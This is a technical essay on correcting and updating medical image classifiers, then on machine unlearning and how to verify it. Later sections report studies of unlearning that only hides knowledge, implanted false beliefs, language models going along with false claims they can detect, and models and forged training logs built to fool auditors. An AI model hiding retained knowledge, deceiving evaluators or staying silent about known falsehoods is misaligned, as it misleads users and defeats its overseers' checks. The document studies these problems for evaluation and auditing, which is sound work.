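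The idea was tested in an online game. Workers decided whether each of 150 objects was defective, with recommendations from a program that was right 80% of the time. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Workers could instead choose an answer that was always correct but earned nothing. Accepting every recommendation would also earn nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning where the program failed, for instance on blue squares.

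Halfway through, an update raised the program's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a version that added no new kinds of error, and others got one that did. Workers and the program together did better with the first version, but with the second they did worse than they would have with no update, because the workers had to learn the new pattern of errors.

The payments show how this can happen. A worker who knows exactly when the old program is wrong accepts its answer on the other 80% of objects and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the new program is wrong on 15% of all objects, and all of them are among the 80% she used to accept. If she keeps accepting the program's answers on that 80%, she accepts correct answers on 65% of objects and wrong ones on 15%, and her average falls to 0.2 cents. This is the worst case, and workers in the game could recover because they learned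 after each object whether they had been right. A doctor may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and may never learn that a patient she sent home had melanoma.

The game also used ordinary online workers and objects with no medical meaning, so we can't infer from it how large the effect is for dermatologists. But new errors in familiar cases, which caused the effect, appeared in medical data too. Bansal and colleagues trained one model to predict deaths in hospital from 200 records and a second from 5,000. The second model had a higher AUC (0.77, up from 0.68) but was right on only 40% of the cases the first had got right. They call this share the compatibility score. In the mole example it is 784/810, or 97%, and for melanomas alone 84/90, or 93%.

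To raise the score, they give extra weight in training to cases that the old model got right. On their three datasets, developers could make updates somewhat more compatible with little loss of performance, but high compatibility could require a larger loss. Yan and colleagues found the same weighting much less useful for image networks. It lowered the negative flip rate only from 6.4% to 5.7% on everyday photographs, and raised it from 7.8% to 11.1% on photographs of plants and animals. For a mole classifier, focal distillation looks like the better choice.

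Correcting the ink association can cause problems even if it produces no negative flips. A dermatologist who has seen many false alarms on marked moles may have learned to ignore such alarms. After the update, an alarm on a marked mole is much more likely to mean cancer, but she may still ignore it. The compatibility score wouldn't detect this because it counts only the model's new errors. The manufacturer therefore has to tell users the new version number, what changed, and how to read the new results.

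### Small losses that add up

If a manufacturer updates its model many times and each version only has to be nearly as good as the last, small losses can add up to a large one. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep", a term from trials that held each new drug to the same standard.

Feng and colleagues simulated how a series of permitted updates can make diagnostic software worse. The margin was 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Each update was within the rules, but after two of them both measures were down by 1.25 points.

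They compared several policies for approving updates. In a second simulation, the proposed versions first improved, then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved version. Specificity was almost the same.

| What each update had to match | Proposals get gradually worse | Proposals improve, then vary |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
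| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing with the latest version allowed a steady decline in the first simulation. Comparing with the original prevented most of that decline, but in the second simulation it let the manufacturer lose improvements it had already made. Only the last policy did well in both simulations. Besides comparing with every version, it limited the total number of bad approvals expected over a run of updates.

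Strict approval can reduce the benefit of good updates. In a simulation where every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under the strict policy and 79.0% under a policy of approving everything. Feng and colleagues also found that the strict policy can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic rules in between.

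These results assume that the patients stay much the same. In a further simulation, where the ranking of the versions kept changing over time, the strict policy averaged 68.7% sensitivity, worse than the 71.2% from keeping the first version. A guarantee based on last year's patients may not hold for this year's. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem.

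### Why the same test images lose their value

A test set becomes less useful each time developers use it to choose a model. Suppose they train 20 versions that would each catch 85% of melanomas in the clinic, and test them all on the same 100 melanomas. Some will score higher than 85% by chance. If the versions' errors were independent, the best score would average about 92%, and the team would report a 7-point improvement that doesn't exist. Real versions share many errors, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller, but it grows with the number of versions.

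If a version of the model misses a melanoma beside a green ruler, developers may add green rulers to the training images. This is a sensible repair, but once the model has trained on green rulers, a good result on them no longer suggests that it can handle ruler designs it hasn't seen.

Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by testing each update only on cases collected after the developers proposed it. A manufacturer that can't collect enough new melanomas could divide its reserved test images into several sets and use a new one for each major update. It could also ask an outside group to hold the images and report only whether the version passed. Developers would then learn much less about the test set, though repeated attempts would still allow a version to pass by chance.

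The old test sets remain useful for finding faults. A new version that misclassifies a melanoma used in ten earlier tests has a real problem. Passing is weaker evidence, since the developers may have tuned the model to those images without meaning to.

### What regulators require

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future updates together with the device. The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan. It announced final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024, and now lists a version dated August 2025 as final (reissued on 18 August, according to National Law Review).

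According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a predetermined change control plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their effects. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one (Mondaq, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Changes outside the plan may still need one.

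A company that discovers the ink problem after approval could therefore use this route only if its plan already covered that kind of retraining. The plan is also a natural place to set the margins, the groups to test, and the earlier versions that each update has to match. Feng and colleagues wrote their paper in response to a 2019 FDA proposal that left such details open.

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation (2017), a manufacturer must tell its notified body, the organisation that certifies all but the lowest-risk devices, about planned changes that could affect safety or performance. The notified body decides whether the changes need a new assessment. Under the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a change to a high-risk system doesn't count as a "substantial modification", and so doesn't require a new assessment, if the manufacturer described it in advance and it formed part of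 the original assessment.

In Great Britain, approved bodies play a similar role under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. In 2023, the MHRA (the British regulator), FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for predetermined change plans. Since June 2025, British rules have required manufacturers to follow a written plan for collecting and reviewing data on devices in use.

### From the test set to the clinic

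The safest first step in a clinic is a silent trial. Both versions score every new patient, but doctors see only the old version's result. Experts then review the cases where the two versions disagree, which include every flip in either direction. In the opening example, that would be 107 of 1,000 lesions. The review should be prompt, because the new version may have detected a melanoma that both the doctors and the old version missed.

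The manufacturer can get an early warning without asking experts to read the images. Rudolph and colleagues ran their system on 15,786 routine X-rays and counted how many it flagged at different thresholds. Running the old and new versions on a year of stored images and comparing these counts would show whether the update is about to double the number of alarms in some group of patients, though not which alarms were correct.

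Miller's group tested Moleanalyzer pro under similar conditions. They photographed 373 suspicious lesions at two Australian clinics and obtained the software's scores only after the consultation, so the scores couldn't affect the doctors' decisions. Every lesion was then biopsied.

The software detected 72 of 114 melanomas, a sensitivity of 63.2%, and its specificity was 53.7%. American and European studies of the same product had reported sensitivities of 81.6–97.1% and specificities of 78.8–88.9%. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of lesions, all of which doctors had already judged suspicious. The sample therefore lacked easy benign moles, and three quarters of the melanomas were still confined to the top layer of the skin. But doctors would most want help with these cases.

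The study tested one released version, so it doesn't show whether an update helped or did harm. It does show why a new version has to be compared with the old one in the same clinics. A new version that caught 75% of melanomas in these clinics would look like a failure beside the published figures, but it would be clearly better than the version the doctors already had.

After a silent trial, the manufacturer can release the update to a few clinics first. It should keep the old version ready and decide beforehand what would trigger a rollback, such as a certain number of lost melanomas. Rollback also carries risk, because it restores the ink problem and clinicians who have just adapted to the new version have to adapt again. Each stored score should carry a version number so that errors can later be traced to the version that made them.

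Monitoring then has to continue, but one clinic will usually see too few cancers to notice a decline. Suppose a clinic photographs 100 melanomas a year and the model's sensitivity falls from 91% to 85%, raising the expected number of misses from 9 to 15. If the clinic raises the alarm at 15 misses, it will have a false alarm about one year in 30 when there is no decline, and will overlook the real decline almost half the time. Manufacturers need to combine results from many clinics to detect a change of this size within a year.

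Even this calculation assumes that the clinic learns about every miss. Doctors rarely remove a mole that both they and the software consider harmless, so a missed melanoma may be discovered years later or at another hospital. Feng and colleagues describe the same problem with a blood test for cancer, whose result influences which patients get a firm diagnosis. To measure misses after release, clinics would have to take a random sample of the patients whose moles the software had cleared and examine them again some months later.

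## Is the association erased or only unused?

After most corrections, the association is probably unused rather than erased. The network can still detect ink, but ink no longer changes the diagnosis. This is good enough for a device whose weights never change, as long as ink has no effect in any kind of photograph the clinic takes. The difference matters more if the manufacturer will retrain the model, because a network that still detects ink can relearn the association quickly.

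### Three states of a corrected model

Suppose a retrained mole classifier passes the paired test, so its scores hardly change when someone marks the skin. The association could be in any of three states:

1. Erased: the network's features carry no information about ink.
2. Unused: the features reveal whether there is ink, but the score doesn't depend on it.
3. Hidden: ink still changes the score, but only in conditions that nobody tested.

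Even a simple network can hide an association from tests that add one feature at a time. For example, a network might have an internal feature that equals 1 only when a photograph contains both ink and a ruler, and that adds 2 to the score. Testers who add only ink or only a ruler to plain photographs will see no effect, but a clinic that photographs ink-marked moles beside a ruler will still get false alarms. Ink, rulers, dark corners, coloured patches and a choice of two cameras make 32 combinations, so testers should at least try the ones that clinics produce most often.

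If a device's weights are fixed, it doesn't matter to patients whether the association is erased or only unused, because ink that doesn't change a photograph's score today won't change it next year. The danger is a hidden association, which a new pen or camera can expose without any change to the model.

For a model that will be retrained, the difference between erased and unused does matter. Suppose one feature equals *c* when there is ink and 0 when there isn't, and the correction has reduced its weight to zero. By the training rule given earlier, a marked melanoma raises that weight by *η*(1 − *p*)*c*. Ink adds the weight times *c* to the score, so its effect on the score grows by

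*η*(1 − *p*)*c*²

If the feature responds to ink three times as strongly, the association returns nine times as fast, at least while only the final step is learning. If no feature responds to ink, the earlier layers have to learn to detect it first.

But erasure only delays the problem, because any network would learn the association from a long enough update on images where ink accompanies melanoma. The original network had no ink association before training and still learned one.

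Complete erasure could also do harm. Some melanomas contain blue or violet areas, so a network that could no longer represent those colours would lose evidence of cancer.

### Reading the ink from the features

To find out whether a network still detects ink, researchers use a linear probe, which means they retrain only the last layer to predict ink instead of melanoma. If the probe does much better than chance on new images, the ink is decodable.

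A probe may be able to decode ink from a network even when ink has no effect on the diagnosis. Suppose a network has two features. The first is the lesion's contribution plus the ink's, the second is the ink's alone, and the score is the first minus the second. If a benign mole contributes −1.5 and ink contributes 2, the features are −1.5 and 0 without ink, and 0.5 and 2 with it. The score is −1.5 either way, although a probe could read the ink perfectly from the second feature and both features have weight in the final step. A network may need to detect ink to cancel its effect on other features.

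The probe also needs balanced images. In the earlier training set, 300 of the 390 marked lesions were melanomas, compared with 700 of the 9,610 unmarked ones. A probe that recognised only melanoma would detect ink in that set with an AUC of 0.85, even if the network had no information about ink. Researchers can avoid this by using images in which melanomas and benign moles are equally likely to be marked.

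A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because a linear classifier can miss information that the network represents in a more complicated way. In the last layer's features, a linear probe can detect ink at least as well as the model's score does, because the score is a weighted sum of those features. If ink raised every score by 2, and scores otherwise varied with a standard deviation of 1, the score alone would detect ink with an AUC of 0.92. If ink raised every score by only 0.1, the AUC would be 0.53, which would be easy to mistake for chance in a small test. The paired test measures such a shift directly, so a probe can't replace it.

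### What survives a correction?

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared the features networks learn through ordinary training and through methods such as group DRO. On the Waterbirds photographs, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% after ordinary training and 90.6% after group DRO. When they refitted the final layer of both networks on balanced images, the accuracies were 91.1% and 90%. Both networks therefore had about equally good features for telling the birds apart, and group DRO had mostly changed how much each feature counted. Across six image and text tasks, no correction improved the refitted result by more than 1–2 points.

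This suggests that group DRO leaves the association unused but doesn't erase it. It isn't proof, because the comparison concerned information about the bird, not the background. Izmailov and colleagues also trained probes to detect the misleading feature, but they report those results only for ordinary training. Their probe identified the background correctly about 91% of the time, even in the group where it did worst. Training on the bird task had no consistent effect on how easily the background could be decoded. On photographs of faces, where sex is the misleading feature for hair colour, sex became less decodable in many networks, so ordinary training can discard some information about the misleading feature without any correction.

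The network may have learned much of what the probes find before it was trained on the task. A network trained only on everyday photographs, with no Waterbirds images, reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% after a final step was fitted to its features. Training the whole network on the bird task before fitting that step raised the accuracy to 92.9%. A mole classifier that starts from a similar network probably inherits features that respond to violet marks before it is trained on any images of surgical ink. A model can therefore detect ink without ever associating it with melanoma.

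The bird experiment by Fel's group is more direct evidence. Only some versions of the penalty removed the background from the features, so whether a correction erases anything seems to depend on its details.

For chest X-rays, the closest evidence is a study of MedCLIP, the model trained on images and medical text. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes at successive depths of its image network and trained each one to detect a collapsed lung. They then measured each probe's confidence as the distance of its probability from 50%. Confidence stayed low for all patients through the first 13 blocks of layers, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a collapsed lung and stayed below 0.25 for the others. Among patients without a collapsed lung, confidence was higher for those labelled as having a drain. Pedersen's group concludes that small, localised features such as drains exert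 their influence in the late layers, while image noise from a particular scanner does so earlier.

The study doesn't show whether a correction would erase the drain association, since nobody had corrected MedCLIP. The study's probes detected the disease, not the drain, so they don't measure how well drains can be decoded. A confidence value also doesn't show which diagnosis it supports, so a high value for a healthy patient with a drain could mean either "certainly healthy" or "probably ill". The probes were trained on X-rays in which drains accompany the disease, so they may have learned the association themselves from features that only indicate drains.

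A better study would train probes to detect drains before and after a correction, using data in which drains are equally common among sick and healthy patients. Izmailov's group knew of no healthy patients with drains in the NIH archive, because the drain labels covered only sick patients, and they argued that a detector for that dataset needn't ignore drains. But the automatic labels used by Pedersen's group marked a drain in 10,494 (46%) of the 22,931 disease-free test X-rays from the same archive. The earlier check of five images showed that these labels contain errors, but they suggest that the archive does include healthy patients with drains, whose X-rays could be labeled by hand.

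### How fast does the association come back?

A relearning test measures what a probe can't, which is how close the corrected model is to making the old mistake again. For ink, it would work like this:

1. Take a copy of the corrected model and a copy of a control model that never held the association. Both should be about equally accurate, with an ink effect close to zero.
2. Train both briefly on the same images, in which ink is more common beside melanomas.
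3. After every few training steps, measure the mean shift in score on pairs of marked and unmarked photographs that neither model has trained on.
4. Repeat with several random starts, then discard the copies.

Suppose that after 40 steps of retraining on images that contain the association, ink raises the corrected model's scores by 1. This result alone means little, because any network can learn the association from such images. If the control needs 400 steps to reach the same point, the correction left some of the association in the model. If the control needs 45, the correction left almost nothing that speeds up retraining.

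A good control is a network of the same type, trained from the start on a set in which ink is equally common among melanomas and benign moles. A network that has never seen ink isn't suitable, because its training hasn't determined how it responds to ink, as the dark-corner experiment showed. Few developers are likely to train the control, partly because it requires a full training run. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides something similar for language models, with matching models trained with and without certain material.

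Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, show how much the control matters for image classifiers. They used unlearning methods to remove each network's ability to recognise one class of everyday objects, then gave the network a short, standard update to its final step and measured its accuracy on that class. The control was a network trained from scratch without the class. The table gives average accuracy on the removed class after the update, for the control and four of the ten unlearning methods.

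| | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | TinyImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, never trained on the class | 32.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2% | 97.1% | 44.2% |
| SCRUB | 33.2% | 75.0% | 35.8% |
| SalUn | 80.9% | 35.7% | 22.8% |
| Negative Gradient+ | 23.1% | 69.3% | 30.6% |

Before the update, average accuracy on the removed class was at most 8.4% for all four of these methods, so by the usual measure they had all worked. After the update, even the control, a network trained without the class, correctly classified a third of the removed class on CIFAR-10. Features that separate the other classes evidently help to identify the missing one too. Without the control, a tester would conclude that SCRUB had failed on CIFAR-10, although it did no worse than the control. On CIFAR-100, SCRUB's 75.0% is well above the control's 46.7%, so SCRUB probably left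 some information about the class in the network there.

Dehghani and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the excess over the control. The ranking of the methods also varies by dataset, so a method that does well on one set of images may not do well on moles. *UNO* (2025) found that results also depended on the dataset in networks that generate images. On handwritten digits, every unlearned network produced less of the removed material after the test than the control did, but results on other datasets differed sharply, and behaviour just after unlearning didn't predict them.

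The medical studies described in earlier sections judged their corrections by accuracy, AUC, or edited and paired images, not by a relearning test. It is unclear whether anyone has run one on a medical classifier. Dehghani's group used only everyday images, and removing a whole class is a different task from removing the influence of ink on a diagnosis.

### Does removed knowledge return in language models?

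Researchers have studied persistence most in language models, where unlearning usually means removing knowledge of a subject or a set of texts. *SoK* (2025), a review of this work, concludes that the methods tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it. Developers routinely train language models further for new tasks, which can accidentally undo the removal. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that even training on unrelated tasks can quickly bring removed information back, and presents a training method that reduces this effect.

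In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) measured how completely the knowledge returns. One method lowered a model's accuracy on the removed texts from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate. Brief further training brought it back to about 77%. They sorted the outcomes by whether further training reverses the forgetting and whether the model's other abilities also collapse. Lasting removal without wider damage was the rarest outcome, and they found only one case that looked like it.

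These results are less conclusive than they seem, because the further training used the removed texts themselves and there was no control model. A model that had never seen the texts might also have improved. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They used a language model released before a set of questions about invented authors existed, so it couldn't have learned the answers. Training it on some of the questions still improved its accuracy on the rest. The questions must share patterns that help a model guess, and researchers running a relearning test without a control would mistake that gain for surviving knowledge.

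The same paper cites an earlier result that is harder to explain away. A model answered 64.4% of multiple-choice questions correctly before unlearning a biology subject, 29.9% afterwards, and 62.4% after training on only five more examples. Five examples can hardly have taught the model the answers to so many questions, and Feng, Xu and colleagues accept the recovery as a sign of weak unlearning.

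Two newer methods did better in their developers' own tests. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed five topics from a language model, then retrained it on two of them. The model answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics correctly after 200 training steps, and 9 of 60 after 1,000. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested a model that answers questions about images. Retraining on a fifth of the removed visual data raised its accuracy on that material only from 29.3% to 30.6%. Removed knowledge therefore doesn't always return, but a developer can't tell whether it will from the model's behaviour just after unlearning.

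### How deeply does new knowledge take hold?

A correction also has to replace the old association, and the replacement can be shallow too. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in language models, such as a claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They measured what they call belief depth by testing whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal features for the fact resembled those for true statements.

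Telling the model the fact in its instructions worked in related tasks but failed when the model was challenged. Direct edits to the weights often produced one consequence of the fact but not the others. Training on 40,000 varied documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, was most effective. The model then used plausible facts widely and defended them in debate. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge still failed some tests. One model, trained on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square, used that law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the error in a text.

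Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. This worked for most of the falsehoods but not for the most plausible ones. They warn that a falsehood the probes can distinguish isn't necessarily one the model "disbelieves", since the probes may be detecting traces of the training documents. The same limit applies to reading ink from a mole classifier's features.

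The gravity example resembles a hidden association, because the answer depends on how someone asks. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this dependence in all eight language models they tested. They wrote 300 false claims and presented each one both directly and as part of a routine task, such as drafting a document. The suppression rate, which is the share of directly corrected claims that a model went along with during the task, ranged from 19.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 89.6% (259 of 289 claims) for GPT-5.1. Four of the eight models had rates above 80%.

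The tasks included an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments, so some models may have stayed silent because they were following it. Chen's group argues that the models still detect the error. In one model they examined closely, the internal features for the false claim were almost identical in both settings, and so was the model's uncertainty about the words. But identical words would tend to produce similar features whether or not the model detects an error, so this is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The models also hadn't been retrained to correct the claims, so the study shows how behaviour can depend on context, but not whether a correction wears off.

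### What carries over to a mole classifier?

The figures from language models don't apply to a mole classifier, which has no instructions to follow and no conversation in which to change its answer. Its only input is the image, which makes a hidden association easier to look for, though the number of possible images is still enormous. Unlearning in language models also has a different aim, which is to remove knowledge. A mole classifier can safely detect ink as long as ink doesn't change the diagnosis.

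The speed of recovery may also differ between types of model. Ordinary brief retraining on a few removed examples often restores knowledge in language models, but *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) reports that it did not restore removed classes in image classifiers. The paper warns that this doesn't make the classifiers safe.

A test of a mole classifier still needs a control, because any network can learn an association from images that contain it. The test can also use Chen and colleagues' design, which keeps the content the same and changes the setting. Testers could score the original photographs in marked and unmarked pairs, then send the same pairs through the clinic's whole routine, with its own camera, file compression and cropping. If ink has no effect on the originals but raises the scores of the compressed copies, retraining only hid the association.

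The risk from later training also applies in a clinic, where a routine update can bring the association back. If the next update uses last year's photographs, and doctors marked many of the melanomas but few of the benign moles, training will increase the weight on ink even in a network that had lost all trace of the association. The manufacturer can prevent this by keeping marked benign moles in every future training set, in the right proportion, and repeating the paired test after each update. This takes far less work than finding out whether the network can still detect ink.

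## Can anyone prove that a model has unlearned something?

Nobody can prove from a finished model alone that it has forgotten a particular training record, because the same weights could have come from training with or without that record. A company can at most prove that it followed a certain retraining procedure, if it keeps logs and lets an auditor check them. A claim that a model no longer uses ink is easier to check, because anyone who can run the model can test how it responds to photographs. A program can also prove that no ink mark in a defined set changes the score by more than a chosen amount, but someone first has to describe those marks mathematically.

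### Forgetting a record and forgetting an association

Most research on unlearning is about deleted records. Suppose a patient uses her "right to be forgotten" under European data protection law and asks a company to remove her photograph. Deleting the file isn't enough, because the photograph has influenced the model's weights. The company wants the model it would have had if it had never trained on her photograph.

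Training is partly random, so the same images give a slightly different model each time. Unlearning is exact if it produces models with the same probability distribution as training from scratch on the remaining images. The simplest exact method is to retrain from scratch. Another, called SISA, needs less computation. It splits the training images into separate groups, trains a model on each, and combines their answers. If the patient's photograph is in one of ten equal groups, the company has to retrain only that group's model, which is about a tenth of the work.

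Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights so that the result is close to a retrained model, either in its weights or in its answers. Some approximate methods come with a guarantee. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of ways to verify unlearning, give the definition. For every set *S* of possible models,

e^(−*ε*) ≤ P(unlearned model is in *S*) / P(retrained model is in *S*) ≤ e^*ε*

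With *ε* = 0.1, no outcome is more than about 10.5% more likely, or 9.5% less likely, than it would be after real retraining, so inspecting the model reveals very little about whether it was ever trained on the photograph. The early proofs covered simple models, such as a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights. The final step of a mole classifier fits that description, but a guarantee for that step wouldn't cover the layers below it if they were also trained on the photograph. Later proofs extend to deep networks, but the methods require a lot of computing and storage.

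No such reference model exists for a wrong association. In the earlier training set, ink appeared beside 300 of 1,000 melanomas and 90 of 9,000 benign lesions. The table shows what would result if a company deleted different records and retrained from scratch.

| Records deleted | Melanomas with ink | Benign lesions with ink | What the new model learns about ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 marked melanomas | 0% | 1% | It counts against melanoma |
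| 293 of the marked melanomas | 1% | 1% | It counts neither way |
| All 390 marked images | 0% | 0% | Nothing, so its response to ink is unpredictable |

The unlearning is exact in all three rows, yet the three models treat ink differently. Deciding that ink should not affect the diagnosis takes medical knowledge, which deleting records can't supply. Developers can also correct the model without deleting anything, by adding marked benign moles to the training data.

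### When developers know only some of the bad records

Research on faulty training data is closer to the ink problem. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel and colleagues (2024) consider a developer who discovers that someone has tampered with part of the training data but can identify only a small share of the affected records. The aim is to change the model's behaviour by correcting its answers on the kind of input that the tampering affected.

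*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out that retraining without the identified records is no longer the standard to aim for, because the unidentified ones are still in the training set. In the ink example, if the company finds and deletes 240 of the 300 marked melanomas (80%), the weight on ink falls by only 43%, from 3.75 to 2.14. Ink still multiplies the model's predicted odds of melanoma by more than 8.

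*Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that starts from as little as one affected test case and estimates which training records led the model to its faulty answer. In tests on several kinds of deliberate data poisoning, retraining without those records removed the effect. A developer might apply it to a marked benign mole that sets off a false alarm, and it would presumably pick out the marked melanomas in the training data.

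But those melanomas are genuine photographs with correct labels. The problem is how many there are relative to the marked benign moles, so no single record causes it, and deleting all of them would over-correct the model. Corrective unlearning has the right aim for the ink problem, but its usual method of removing bad records doesn't fit.

### Checking answers and checking weights

Xue and colleagues divide verification methods into behavioural ones, which examine the model's answers, and parametric ones, which examine its weights or the record of how it was trained. One behavioural method uses a planted trigger:

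1. Before handing over her images, a data owner adds a small pattern to some of them and gives those images a wrong label.
2. The company trains its model, which learns to link the pattern with the wrong label.
3. The owner asks the company to delete her images.
4. She sends the model new images with the pattern and counts how often it returns the planted label.

Suppose a model returns the planted label 90% of the time if it still has the link, and 10% of the time if it never had it. If the owner sends ten images and objects when the model gives five or more of them the planted label, she will wrongly accuse an honest company about once in 600 tests. About once in 7,000 tests, she will miss a company that did nothing.

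The trigger is a wrong association someone planted on purpose, and the final step resembles the paired test for ink. But the method suits medicine poorly, because it puts wrongly labelled images into a diagnostic model and the owner has to plan for it before training. Other behavioural methods need no planted data. They measure the model's accuracy on the deleted records, use its confidence to estimate whether it was trained on a record, or time how fast it relearns. None offers a formal guarantee, and Xue and colleagues cite a study in which a model passed one test of unlearning and failed another.

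The best-known parametric method is called proof of unlearning:

1. While it retrains, the company keeps a log of the weights after each step, the batch of images used in that step, and the rule for updating the weights.
2. The auditor takes the weights from one entry, repeats the update with the listed images, and compares the result with the weights in the next entry.
3. The auditor accepts the step if the difference is below a small tolerance. Some difference is normal, because computers can round numbers differently.
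4. The auditor also checks that none of the batches contains a deleted record.

The log has a weakness that affects any attempt to prove deletion from weights, even though it looks like strong evidence because each entry has to follow from the one before.

### The same weights with and without the record

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that no one can tell from a model's weights which records produced them. Each training step uses the average of the changes computed from the images in a batch, and different images can give the same average. Suppose the patient's photograph would lower the weight on ink by 0.62 and the other image in the batch would lower it by 0.18, an average of 0.40. Two images from other patients that would lower it by 0.50 and 0.30 also average 0.40, so a step using them would produce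 the same weight without her photograph.

A company that wants to avoid retraining could therefore keep its old model and edit the old log, replacing every batch that contains her photograph with one that has nearly the same average. The weights in the log would stay the same. The edited log would describe a way to reach this model without her photograph, although the company had used it. Because the same weights would be consistent with training either with or without the photograph, neither the final model nor the sequence of weights that led to it can prove deletion.

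Matching an average is easy for one weight but much harder for all of a network's weights at once. Averages over larger batches vary less, however, and Thudi and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the chance of finding a match within any fixed tolerance approaches 100% as the batches grow. When they tested the method on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, using batches of 1,000 images, the substitute steps produced weights only about 0.000001 away from the logged ones.

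"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that the only auditable claim a company can make about unlearning is about its procedure. The company can show that it used an algorithm designed to remove a record's influence, and that outsiders could check each step.

### How good are the forgeries?

Later work suggests that auditors can catch forged logs of this kind. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the weights differ when someone honestly repeats a training step on other hardware. Existing forgeries often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who sets the tolerance at the level of honest error would reject them. If the original hardware and software are available, the auditor can demand an exact match, which Suliman and colleagues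 say may be necessary for medical data.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, give a mathematical reason for optimism. They prove under certain assumptions that the set of data points that could replace a given record in one training step, within a tolerance *ε*, shrinks in volume at least as fast as *ε*^((*d*−*r*)/2). Here *d* is the number of values in a record and *r* is a smaller number that depends on the model. If *d* − *r* is 10, a tolerance ten times stricter makes the bound 100,000 times smaller. The rarity of these points doesn't rule out forgery, because a forger can search for them, but Dixit and colleagues argue that the substitutes would look unusual enough for statistical tests to detect.

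These replies deal with logs that describe steps the company never took. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more troubling case, in which the company does retrain without the deleted records but chooses which of the remaining records to use at each step. The paper shows that the retrained model can keep much of what the original learned from the deleted records and still pass both trigger tests and replay. A stricter tolerance doesn't help, because every step in the log is real. An auditor would probably have to fix the order of the records in advance, so that the company can't choose it.

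Stronger technology can secure the log but doesn't solve this problem by itself. Xue and colleagues describe one system that trains inside tamper-resistant hardware and another that produces a short cryptographic proof that a computation followed the stated rules. Both require substantial computing resources. They can prove that the company carried out the logged steps, but an accurate log of badly chosen steps would still pass. For this reason, *zkUnlearner* (2025), a framework for proving unlearning without revealing the data, treats resistance to forgery as a separate requirement.

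### Looking inside, with matched controls

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, propose a test that needs neither training logs nor planted triggers. They first show why an auditor shouldn't rely on a model's answers alone. They built models that changed their final answers without changing their internal features. Three standard behavioural tests classified these models as unlearned in 97.0% of trials when the request was to forget a whole class of images, and in 97.7% when it was to forget particular images.

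Their own test, Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), compares the features inside the old and new models:

1. The auditor runs both models on the deleted images and on an equal number of retained ones. For requests to forget particular images, the retained ones come from the same classes.
2. For each image, the auditor measures four kinds of change: which features are active, how far the whole list of features has moved, whether the image's nearest neighbours are still the same, and whether it fits less well among other images of its kind.
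3. The auditor subtracts the average change in the retained images from the average change in the deleted ones. This removes changes that affect the whole model, which any retraining would cause.
4. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, the auditor shuffles the labels "deleted" and "retained" many times and recalculates the gaps.
5. The new model passes if the second-largest of the four gaps, each measured relative to its own chance variation, is bigger than chance would explain. At least two kinds of evidence therefore have to agree.

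On everyday images and faces, RUV gave the right verdict on real unlearning in 98.9% of trials for whole classes and 94.9% for particular images. It rejected 99.5% and 99.8% of the deceptive models. In one set of tests, leaving out the matched controls lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 84.2% for classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for particular images. RUV also usually rejected models that had only received more ordinary training or had unlearned the wrong images.

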